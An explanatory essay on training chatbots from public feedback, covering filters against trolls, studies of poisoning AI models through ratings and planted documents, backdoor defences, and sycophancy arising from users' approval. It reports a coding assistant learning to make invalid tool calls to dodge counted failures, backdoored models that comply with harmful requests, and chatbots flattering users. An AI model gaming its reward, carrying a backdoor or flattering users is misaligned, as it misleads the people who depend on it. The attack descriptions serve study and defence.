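Developers who train chatbots on feedback from the public usually batch and filter it. Batching means collecting feedback for a while before training on it, so that no user can change the chatbot while other people are talking to it. Filtering means removing suspect feedback or giving it less weight. The best-tested filters compare each user's feedback with everyone else's, so they work well against trolls who openly contradict the other users, but badly against trolls who supply abuse that is hard to recognise and mark it as harmless. In one experiment, filtering against the second kind of troll made the result worse than not filtering at all.

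### What the delay is for

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022 so that it could learn from the people who talked to it. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) qualify the word "continually" in their title with a footnote, where they explain that Meta would train the chatbot in large successive batches rather than update it during conversations. They mention Tay as an example of the trouble hostile users can cause.

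Suppose again that 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 users conspire to teach it insults. If the chatbot learned from each rating as it arrived, the conspirators could watch it get ruder over an afternoon, see which tricks worked, and repeat them. If the developer trains it once a week, the conspirators can't see which tricks are working between updates, and other users aren't exposed to a ruder chatbot in the meantime.

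The developer can use the week to look at the data. One thumbs-up on an insult could be a joke between friends. A hundred accounts that joined on the same day and approve of nothing but insults are more suspicious, but the developer can only see that pattern by looking at everyone's ratings together. After training, the developer can test the new version against the old one before anyone outside the company uses it. If the test misses a problem, the developer can go back to the old version. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update in about a day because it had kept the March version.

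Unless someone examines the batch, batching only delays hostile users' ratings by a few days. A test before release catches only the problems it measures, which is how the GPT-4o update passed.

### How often developers update

Few companies have described in detail how they train on live feedback. Among those that did in 2025 and 2026, the time between updates ranges from hours to weeks.

Cursor has the fastest training cycle. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) explains that the company trains Tab on which suggestions people accept and reject, and needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Jain writes that this is unusual, since most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model every few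 months.

Cursor has a technical reason to use feedback quickly. Its training method estimates how to improve a model from the results of that model's own actions. Once the model has changed, reactions to the previous version are less reliable for training because they may concern mistakes the new version no longer makes. A developer who waits a month to inspect feedback therefore makes it less useful.

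*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a five-hour training cycle for Cursor's coding assistant, Composer, that still has the main parts of batching. The company gathers billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, computes one update, runs automated tests on the result, and releases it only if there is no significant decline. In an A/B test, 2.28% more of the assistant's edits stayed in users' projects, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But people can read little of the data in five hours, so almost all the checking has to be automatic.

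Neither of Cursor's articles describes a check for hostile users. A coding assistant probably needs one less than a public chatbot does, because anyone who accepts bad suggestions puts bad code in their own project and has no audience. Jackson and colleagues do describe a problem caused by the company's own filtering. Discarding data changes what a model is rewarded for, even when the discarded examples look useless. Composer sometimes has to call a tool, such as a program that reads files, and the engineers had been discarding every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. The engineers fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and scoring them as failures.

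Meta updates the model behind its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more slowly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that it released eight versions between July 2024 and April 2025, a little under one a month. Before each round of training, the company filters conversations for privacy and safety, thins out very similar messages, and caps each character's share of the conversations at 3%. Meta says the last two steps are for variety, but they would also weaken a crude attack. If a hundred people pasted the same message into conversations with the same character, most of the copies would never reach training.

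Meta then asks trained annotators to judge the answers, and their preferences supply most of the reward signal. Nie and colleagues give users' reactions a secondary role because these remain "inherently noisy despite extensive filtering". They tried five kinds, including a "love" reaction like the one in Meta's earlier experiment with hearts. They kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them only to help select example answers for the model to imitate. A troll can still influence which conversations Meta trains on, but has little influence over what counts as a good answer. This is a strong defence against dishonest ratings, but Meta has to pay for judgements that users would give for free.

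Each new version also went through a seven-day A/B test against the old one. Seven of the eight increased the engagement measures Meta was targeting.

### Judging an example by itself or by its author

A developer who wants to train on users' own judgements has to decide which ones to believe. In 2022, Ju and colleagues compared several automatic ways of doing this. Each of their examples is a sentence that a user has marked "safe" or "unsafe", and the goal is to train a classifier, a program that sorts new sentences into those two groups.

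Their simplest filter, per-example removal, uses a standard technique called cross-validation:

1. Split the examples into several parts and set one part aside.
2. Train a classifier on the other parts, then use it to predict the marks in the part set aside.
3. Discard every example where the prediction and the user's mark disagree.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts, and train the final classifier on whatever is left.

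Setting part of the data aside matters because a classifier that had already trained on a troll's false mark might have memorised it. The filter works only if the rest of the data is good enough to expose the false marks. The classifier will also sometimes be wrong, so the filter will discard some correct marks and keep some false ones.

Per-user removal applies the same predictions to each person's marks as a whole. If more than a set share of someone's marks differ from the classifier's predictions, the filter discards everything that person contributed. This method relies on trolls' tendency to be repeat offenders. Shuster and colleagues saw this tendency in BlenderBot 3's early conversations, where people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another.

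Adding up a person's marks helps because a single disagreement with the classifier could easily come from either an honest user or a troll. If the classifier is right 70% of the time, it will agree with an honest and accurate user on about seven examples out of ten. It will agree with a troll who gives the wrong mark 80% of the time on about four, mostly when both are wrong. After ten examples, the two users' records usually look quite different.

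Removing all of a user's feedback discards useful examples if trolls are sometimes honest. The combined filter therefore removes all feedback from only the worst users and filters everyone else's example by example.

The last filter, which Ju and colleagues call soft per-user robust removal, never bans anyone. It gives each example a score that mixes trust in the example with trust in its author:

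score = α × trust in this example + (1 − α) × average trust in the author's other examples.

Trust in an example is the probability that the classifier assigned to the mark the user chose. If a user marks a sentence as safe and the classifier gives it a 60% chance of being safe, the trust is 0.6. The developer chooses α, which sets how much the example itself counts, and a threshold below which the filter drops examples.

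With equal weights (α = 0.5) and a threshold of 0.5, the filter's decision on that example depends on the author's other examples. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the filter drops the example. If they average 0.9, the score is 0.75, and the filter keeps it. At α = 1, the author's other examples would not count, and the method would be the same as per-example removal.

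### The SafetyMix experiment

Ju and colleagues tested these filters on SafetyMix, a benchmark they built from sentences that crowdworkers had written for an earlier study. The users were artificial, and half of them were trolls. The researchers divided 200 sentences among the users, about ten each. The standard troll gave the wrong mark 80% of the time, so about 40% of all the marks were false. The researchers then measured the trained classifier's error rate on 1,000 clean sentences, giving safe and unsafe sentences equal weight, so that guessing would produce an error rate of 50%.

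The error was 31% without a filter, 19% with per-example removal, and 12% with the combined filter. Removing every false mark reduced it to 8%, which was possible only because the researchers knew which marks were false.

| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who reverse marks | Lazy trolls who mark at random | Trolls who mark disguised abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
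| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Both together | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Per-user removal alone did worse than per-example removal against the standard trolls, partly because it discarded the fifth of the trolls' marks that were correct, which matters when there are only 200 examples. When every user was honest, the filters raised the error only slightly, from 4% to 6% at worst.

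The improvement from 31% to 12% wasted a lot of good data. The combined filter caught 83% of the false marks, but only 54% of what it discarded was false. At those rates, a set of 200 examples with 80 false marks would shrink to about 77 examples, of which about 14 would still be false. The proportion of false marks would fall from 40% to 18%, but more than half of the data would be lost. A company with millions of ratings can tolerate this loss more easily than a small project can, unless the discarded examples include most of the honest information about some rare subject.

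The results are more worrying in the last column of the table, which covers users whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. These users contribute only unsafe sentences that are hard to recognise, such as an insult without any rude words, and always mark them as safe. The three filters that look at users' records gave errors of 28% to 38%, compared with 21% for no filter.

The researchers suggest that part of the problem is that nobody labels this kind of disguised abuse correctly, so the data contains no examples that contradict the trolls' labels. A classifier trained on this data learns to label disguised abuse as safe. Its predictions then match the trolls' labels, which makes the trolls appear reliable. The classifier may also label ordinary abuse as safe, in which case the filter removes examples from honest users who marked it as unsafe. The results for per-example removal are consistent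 with this explanation. That method caught only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the examples it removed were correctly labeled.

The results for per-user removal fit this explanation less well. That filter removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and nothing else, which should have helped, yet it produced the highest error of all. Ju and colleagues do not explain this. With so few examples in each run and only ten runs, the size of the harm is probably less reliable than the finding that none of the filters helped.

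SafetyMix is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of how well filters work. Its classifier had 128 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A modern language model would recognise many disguised insults without any user feedback, which should make the gaslight trolls of 2022 easier to catch. But trolls can also use subtler falsehoods, and the filter will still struggle with any that the classifier cannot recognise and honest users do not happen to contradict. The experiment also covered only one round of training, so it did not test whether mistakes would build up as a chatbot learns repeatedly from filtered feedback.

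### What BlenderBot 3's users did

Artificial trolls behave exactly as researchers specify, so Ju and colleagues also tested whether a user's record helps identify bad messages from real people. They took 527 messages from 81 public conversations with BlenderBot 3 and had three crowdworkers judge each one. The soft score identified the bad messages more accurately than per-example removal. This was an easier problem than the one in SafetyMix, though, because the filter only had to recognise rude or useless messages, and a person can be rude to a chatbot while rating its answers honestly.

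*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback that Meta had collected from the public. It counted a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety check had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a limit it describes as fairly arbitrary. About 30% of participants had adversarial conversations.

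In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers rated 92% of the chatbot messages that users liked as good, compared with 85% of messages that had received no feedback. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 81% and 77%. Likes from hostile users were therefore a weaker but still positive sign of quality. When these users complained that a message was off topic, crowdworkers agreed slightly more often than they did with other users' complaints. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations may be genuine. A developer who discarded the ratings of everyone who swore at the chatbot could therefore lose a good deal of honest criticism.

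Users can also look more or less dishonest depending on how researchers combine crowdworkers' ratings. In a sample of conversations with BlenderBot 3's initial users, Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with only 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, and wondered whether trolls were responsible. But they had counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. Xu and colleagues used the majority rating on a larger sample and found about 90% agreement with likes. Much of the original disagreement was probably due to the stricter rule.

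Xu and colleagues then applied per-user removal to 94,428 real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and trained a reward model on what remained. Its accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. This gain is far smaller than the filters achieved in SafetyMix, as one would expect if most of the real ratings were honest.

Paying for labels helped much more. A reward model trained on about 23,000 ratings from crowdworkers was 88.8% accurate, and adding the filtered public ratings raised that to 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworkers somewhat, because the researchers defined the right answer as one on which three crowdworkers agreed. Still, the public's ratings added little once Meta had a quarter as many paid ones. On a separate test of telling safe messages from unsafe ones, adding the public's ratings lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 87.6%. The researchers had to add existing collections of safety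 examples to raise it to 98%.

They also trained a small version of the chatbot to imitate everything its users had written, which is how people usually assume Tay learned. The share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 83% to 79%. Training on the chatbot's own past replies, which the reward model had sorted into good and bad, raised the share to 90%. That figure overstates the improvement, because the same reward model was used to sort the training data and to rate the results. But the full-sized chatbot that came out of this research, BlenderBot 3x, also did better with human judges, who rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

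### Learning from consistent trolls

All of these filters rely on honest users to expose the trolls, so they could fail if there are enough trolls. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes a method that can work even when trolls are the majority. The method is borrowed from essay grading, where a fair mark has to allow for how strict each examiner is.

The developer shows each sentence to several users. If Ann and Ben always agree and Carl always says the opposite, Carl's marks are as informative as theirs, because anyone who knows his habit can reverse them. If a troll is wrong 95% of the time, his reversed marks are as reliable as those of an honest user who is wrong 5% of the time. Random marks are useless whether or not they are reversed.

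A statistical technique called latent class analysis finds these habits without being given the right answers. It sorts the sentences into two groups and estimates how often each user calls the sentences in each group safe. It then uses those estimates to sort the sentences again, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. The method doesn't use the content of the sentences, so it takes little compute and needs no language model.

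This still doesn't show which group is safe, because the pattern would be the same if all users were honest or if all were trolls who reversed everything. Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe, reasoning that any decent chatbot says acceptable things more than half the time.

He tested the method on 200 sentences and 50 artificial users, with five users marking each sentence. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their marks, the method recovered the correct marks with high accuracy, whereas a simple majority vote would mostly have matched the trolls' marks. When 90% of the users marked at random nearly all the time, the method did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote.

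The result is elegant, but the method would be awkward to use on a chatbot. Users would have to judge sentences from other people's conversations, which raises privacy problems, and each of Ilagan's users had to mark about 20 of them. He lacked the computing power to compare his method directly with the earlier filters. The assumption about the larger group is also a weak point. An attacker who could submit enough abuse to make most of a batch unsafe would reverse every label, and the chatbot would then learn the opposite of what honest users had said.

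It also gives each user one fixed set of habits. A troll who is honest about all but one subject would look reliable.

### Newer filters

More recent work deals with choices between two answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that, like Ilagan's, estimates each person's reliability and the true preference together. It then adjusts how much each example influences training, instead of keeping or discarding it. The method allows for both careless and hostile raters, but it needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, and users of a public chatbot mostly ask their own questions.

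In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose that when a chatbot asks a user to choose between two answers, as ChatGPT sometimes does, one should come from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, without telling the user which is which. People who read carefully will choose the stronger model's answer more often than people who click at random, whatever they asked.

In their model, the chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

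1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often a careful person would prefer the stronger model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62%, and someone who clicks at random 50%. Over 50 choices, that is 37, 31 and 25. The developer estimates everyone's attentiveness from these counts and trains only on the more attentive users.

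To test this, Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 choices each, dropped the least attentive fifth, and used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original. On one set of questions, filtering raised this win rate from 63% to 67% with one mixture of users and from 58% to 64% with another. On a second set, the gains were six percentage points and one percentage point.

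The filter stopped helping when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then made the same choices on average. A developer using the filter must therefore deliberately give some users worse answers.

These simulated users were careless, not hostile. A user who always deliberately chose the worse answer would pick the stronger model less often than chance, so the filter would probably rank them at the bottom and drop them, but Cai and Li did not test this. A more careful saboteur who chose honestly on 49 questions and dishonestly on the one that mattered would pass as attentive. The filter also treats the average person's preference as the correct one, so it cannot remove a taste for flattery that most users share.

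## Can a small hostile group still corrupt a model that is trained in batches?

A small hostile group can still corrupt a model trained in batches, at least in the laboratory. Researchers at MIT and IBM got false claims into a small language model using only prompts and thumbs ratings, and thousands of honest ratings on other subjects did not prevent it. The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, and it is unclear whether the attack would get past a commercial developer's checks. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of hostile users corrupting a commercial chatbot this way.

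### Outnumbering honest users on one question

Developers who train on large batches often count on dilution, expecting many honest ratings to outweigh a few hostile ones. This works when both groups rate answers to the same question, but on an obscure question a tiny share of a chatbot's users can supply most of the ratings, as the hundred conspirators did for insults.

Suppose a chatbot's users give 50,000 ratings a week, of which five concern a small manufacturer of bicycle helmets. Twenty people who want the chatbot to call these helmets dangerous add ten ratings each. Their 200 ratings are 0.4% of the week's total but 98% of the ratings about the helmets. If the same people targeted the Great Wall instead, and other users gave 2,000 ratings about it, they would supply only 9% of the ratings on that subject.

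More honest users would barely help the manufacturer, because nearly all of their ratings would be about subjects such as recipes and homework, and those ratings don't contradict lies about the helmets. If honest users gave 100,000 ratings a week instead of 50,000, about ten would concern the helmets, and the conspirators would still supply 95% of the ratings on that subject. Honest users would have to give 2 million ratings a week to match the conspirators' number of helmet ratings.

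Unrelated ratings may still help a little. A reward model learns general patterns, so if users usually mark down invented claims, it could give a lower score to a new falsehood on any subject. But this protects much less than having people who know about the helmets rate the answers.

Filters have the same difficulty when no honest user contradicts the hostile ones. The language model behind a filter may also have no information about a small company or an event more recent than its training data.

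### What attackers achieved with prompts and ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested how much an ordinary user could change a model. Their attackers could influence the training data only by writing prompts and giving the model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers mixed these hostile ratings with ordinary feedback and used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion parameters.

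The first test used invented animals, so the model could not have learned about them beforehand. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% were hostile. The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions that offered the attackers' false claim and an answer of the kind the original model would give. The original model gave the false claim the higher probability in 5% of questions. After training, this rose to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack. The figure was 97% when attackers could put their own text into the training data, so limiting them to prompts and ratings did make the attack less effective.

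The second test used four false financial headlines, including one about an emergency rise in American interest rates. The original model already preferred the false headline 34% of the time, which the researchers attributed to the model being fairly weak and tending to make things up. After training on 100 hostile examples among 10,000 honest ones, it preferred the false headline 73% of the time. The July 2025 version of the paper appears to give the same 73% for 1,000 hostile examples, so the hostile share of the feedback may have been 9% rather than 1%.

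The attackers could also make the model favour computer code without a security check. It preferred the insecure code in 53% of tests, up from at most 3%. But in this case 40% of the 5,000 training examples were hostile, which is not a small minority.

None of this did much damage to the model's general knowledge. Its score on a short exam covering many academic subjects stayed around 60%. A developer who checked only general ability before release would have missed the problem, much as OpenAI missed the flattery in GPT-4o.

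The honest feedback in these experiments was unusually easy to overcome. It came from a public dataset that Zephyr had already been trained on, and the researchers chose it because it should barely change the model's behaviour. This setup reasonably represents an attack on a question that nobody else asks. It is less realistic for interest rates, because many people ask chatbots about them and some would mark down a false answer. Hilel and colleagues offer only a hypothesis about why honest feedback failed to cancel the hostile feedback. To test the local-majority explanation directly, researchers would have to add honest ratings on the attacked question and measure how many are needed to undo the damage.

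The paper's claim that a single user could do this also needs qualifying, because the experiments varied the number of hostile examples, not the number of people. One person could certainly give a hundred ratings, but if the developer counted at most five ratings per account in each round of training, the attacker would need 20 accounts.

### Choosing a false answer is easier than writing one

A multiple-choice test shows to which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, but users mostly ask open questions. In the revised version of their paper, Hilel and colleagues therefore also asked open questions and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer repeated the false claims. On invented facts and fake news, the attack succeeded in only 16% of answers, even when half of the 10,000 training examples were hostile.

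The judge gave each answer a combined score, with a weight of 70% on repeating a false claim and 30% on subtler signs of influence, such as unexplained suspicion of the subject. An attack counted as successful at a score of 0.4 or more, so subtle influence alone, which could add at most 0.3, was not enough. The researchers had also changed the training settings for this test because the model could otherwise collapse, and that change may explain some of the gap between the two kinds of test.

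Still, one would expect a gap. Suppose a model initially writes a true sentence once in 10,000 answers and a false one once in a million. If training raises the false sentence to once in 1,000 and leaves the true one alone, the model now favours the false sentence by ten to one. A multiple-choice test would record a complete success for the attackers, even though 999 out of 1,000 answers would not contain the false sentence.

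*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap with DPO. The attackers wanted models to express a negative view of AI when a related subject came up, and they controlled 10% of the preference pairs. Two models learned to prefer the attackers' answer in nearly all of those pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to the answers they wrote for new prompts. The paper suggests this may be because DPO trains a model to favour one answer over another, which does not necessarily make the favoured answer likely.

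When Hilel and colleagues replaced KTO with DPO, their own attack also became much weaker, with success rates of 11% and 5%. The revised abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* says that the effects "persist under both KTO and DPO optimization", which understates how much the choice of training method matters for this attack. The weaker result under DPO may not reassure developers who use a thumbs button, because KTO suits such ratings best.

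DPO does not always protect a model. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), attackers supplied 8% of the preference pairs used to train a small model that answers questions about images. On two of the three tasks, the attack was strong after the second pass through the data and still strong after the fifth. The model remained accurate on ordinary questions throughout. The attackers carefully constructed both answers in each pair, which someone with only a thumbs button cannot do.

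The experiments by Hilel and colleagues covered two invented animals, four headlines and one security flaw, all on a single model that is small by current standards. A larger model might retain its existing knowledge better, or it might learn a new falsehood from fewer examples.

### When a larger dataset gives no protection

The best evidence on how large a hostile group must be comes from a different kind of attack, in which someone plants documents in a model's training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether attackers need to control a fixed percentage of this text or a fixed number of documents. The difference is large for big models, because an attacker who needed 0.1% of the text would have to write far more for a model trained on hundreds of billions of words than for one trained on a few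 billion.

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

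A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to corrupt the models, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack still worked about as often. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service for customers.

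One possible reason, suggested by the helmet example, is that clean documents do not normally contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them does little to change how a model responds to it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution from the extra text.

This research was on training text, not ratings, so it doesn't show that 250 thumbs-ups can corrupt ChatGPT. Someone who plants a document chooses every word in it, while someone who rates an answer can only approve or disapprove of what the chatbot wrote. A backdoor is also easier to hide in a large dataset than a false claim about a well-known subject, because honest examples seldom contain the trigger. But the research still casts doubt on percentages as a measure of risk, so a developer who knows that only 0.4% of ratings are hostile doesn't yet know whether the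 problem is small.

Even a successful backdoor may not last. In another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training a chatbot gets before release. Planted text also has to get into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) models which web text would survive developers' extraction and quality filters, and finds that the poison strongly affected models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

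### Defences tested in 2026

One new defence tries to limit the damage from false ratings without identifying them. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that an attacker can reverse up to K choices in a set of preference pairs, marking the worse answer as the better one. A reversed choice hardly affects training when the two answers are nearly identical, but pushes it hard in the wrong direction when they are very different.

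The developer can measure this before training. The possible damage from reversing a pair is

β × the distance between the two answers,

where the distance is calculated from numerical descriptions of the answers, and β is a setting in DPO. The distance is the same whichever answer the user chose, so an attacker cannot change the score by reversing the choice. The defence then removes the K pairs with the highest scores. A gentler version keeps them but gives them less weight.

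Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs, of which the attacker reversed 30%. They measured how far the trained model's preferences among 100 possible answers differed from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker reversed the most influential pairs, removing them cut this difference from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker chose pairs to steer the model toward a particular goal, the improvement was modest, with a difference of 0.118 compared with 0.130 for a method that used all the pairs and had the same penalty for straying from the starting model.

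This defence is least useful against a small group. Removing influential pairs also removes honest information, and when the attack was small, that loss could do more harm than the attack. The developer also has to estimate the largest number of choices an attacker might have reversed. If the estimate is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the developer throws away more honest feedback than necessary. The guarantee covers only models far simpler than a chatbot, although the researchers ran some preliminary tests on small neural networks.

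Defences against backdoors have had better results. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports cutting the success rate of one attack on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 84% to zero, and of another from 89% to about 1%. Both attacks used poisoned instructions and a trigger phrase, so the results don't show that the method would remove a false belief about a helmet manufacturer that surfaces when a customer asks an honest question.

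For a commercial chatbot, giving strangers less influence over the reward signal, as Meta does with its chatbot characters, may be more effective. A developer who still wants to use public ratings could compare the new model's answers with the old one's on subjects where unusually few accounts gave feedback, and have a person check any that changed. This would take some work, but it would address the rare questions on which dilution fails.

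### Has anyone done it to a real chatbot?

Reports from 2026 describe many people trying to mislead commercial AI systems, mostly through web pages. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning gained 46,000 followers within eight months. Coordinated groups once got the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists with a similar aim. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.

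These incidents show that motivated groups exist, but not that they have changed what a model learned. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim from a page it just found, and the error may disappear when the page does. Attackers also have good reason to prefer false pages to false ratings. A false page can affect answers quickly, and they can check whether it worked by asking the chatbot a question. With false ratings, they have to wait until the model has been trained on the batch.

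The lack of confirmed cases is therefore somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence that ratings are safe. Unlike Tay's abuse, a false claim about an obscure company would look like any other chatbot mistake, and outsiders cannot inspect the ratings to trace its source. Hilel and colleagues contacted major providers about the vulnerability. They had no access to the providers' filters and acknowledge that these may already block the attack.

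## Why does honest approval push a chatbot toward flattery?

Honest approval pushes a chatbot toward flattery if people rate agreeable answers even slightly higher than answers that correct them, because training can turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 found that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side in a personal dispute. The evidence is more mixed on questions of fact, where one test of reward models gave the higher score to agreeing with a mistaken user on only 30 to 40% of questions.

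### Do people rate flattery more highly?

Researchers had evidence that raters preferred agreement well before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities, according to a summary by Shapira and colleagues. Other researchers found that chatbots often became more sycophantic after preference training, and that larger models tended to be worse. But most of this work was observational, so it couldn't separate the effect of people's choices from the effect of the training method.

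*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on how people react to a flattering chatbot.

In one study, 804 people each read about one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. In all four, the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants imagined themselves as that person and read an AI response. Half the responses were GPT-4o's reassuring verdicts, and the other half followed the forum's reasoning in GPT-4o's style.

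In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the chatbot to treat some participants' actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other participants' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

The table compares the ratings of people who got the flattering version with those of people who got the critical one. Trust was rated from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7. The percentages compare the two groups' average ratings.

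| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 (62% higher) | +1.03 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 (9% higher) | +0.46 (9% higher) |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.83 (13% higher) | +0.61 (13% higher) |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 (6% higher) | +0.43 (8% higher) |
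| Trust in its morals | +0.61 (6% higher) | +0.45 (9% higher) |

People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated its advice as better, but they were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour afterwards. A developer who collected only their ratings would have seen the higher score but not the reduced willingness to apologise or change.

The preference was real but modest, and many people evidently thought well of a chatbot that told them they were wrong. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.66 points for the difference in quality ratings. If the two groups were about equal in size and their ratings roughly bell-shaped, this implies that someone from the flattered group would rate the chatbot higher than someone from the criticised group about 59% of the time.

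Participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery. They called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. None of the personal traits the researchers measured, such as age, personality or attitude to AI, significantly changed how strongly people responded to flattery. In the imagined disputes, when the response sounded like a close friend, taking the participant's side added less to their trust in the chatbot's morals and their wish to use it again.

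### Approval against disapproval

The live chats had no neutral version. Participants talked to a chatbot instructed either to approve of them or to condemn them, whatever they had done. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were probably in the right, and the flattering chatbot gave those people the better answer. The higher ratings therefore show that people prefer approval to blanket disapproval, but not how flattery would compare with a tactful answer that weighed both sides.

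The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point, because Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong and the critical response was based on their reasons. Participants still rated the reassuring response higher. But they were reacting to a single message about someone else's life, and the popular verdict on Reddit isn't always right.

Both experiments also measured what people said straight after one session. People who say they would use a chatbot again may not do so, and they may like its answer less once the other person in the dispute has replied.

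Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants in all. They again found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

The flattering chatbot in the experiment was realistic by the standards of 2025. Between March and August of that year, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum. The community had blamed the person asking in every one of these posts, but on average the models sided with that person in 51% of cases. In the *Science* version, they report that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That comparison leaves out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's actions. On general requests for advice,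 the typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of 3,027 questions.

Flattery does not always win people's trust. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that people find a chatbot less trustworthy if it rarely challenges their mistaken premises. Whether flattery wins trust may depend on whether people can check the answer. A user may discover within hours that the chatbot approved a wrong sum, but may never find out whether it was right to say they had treated their sister fairly. If so, users' ratings would be less reliable on personal matters than on practical ones, but nobody appears to have compared the two directly.

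### Who presses the buttons

Cheng and colleagues asked every participant for a rating, while a public chatbot gets ratings only from people who choose to give them. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about their use of the feedback buttons. More than three-quarters were between 18 and 34, and 63% were men. About 41% had used AI or data-science tools in some depth before trying ChatGPT, and 21% had worked in a related field.

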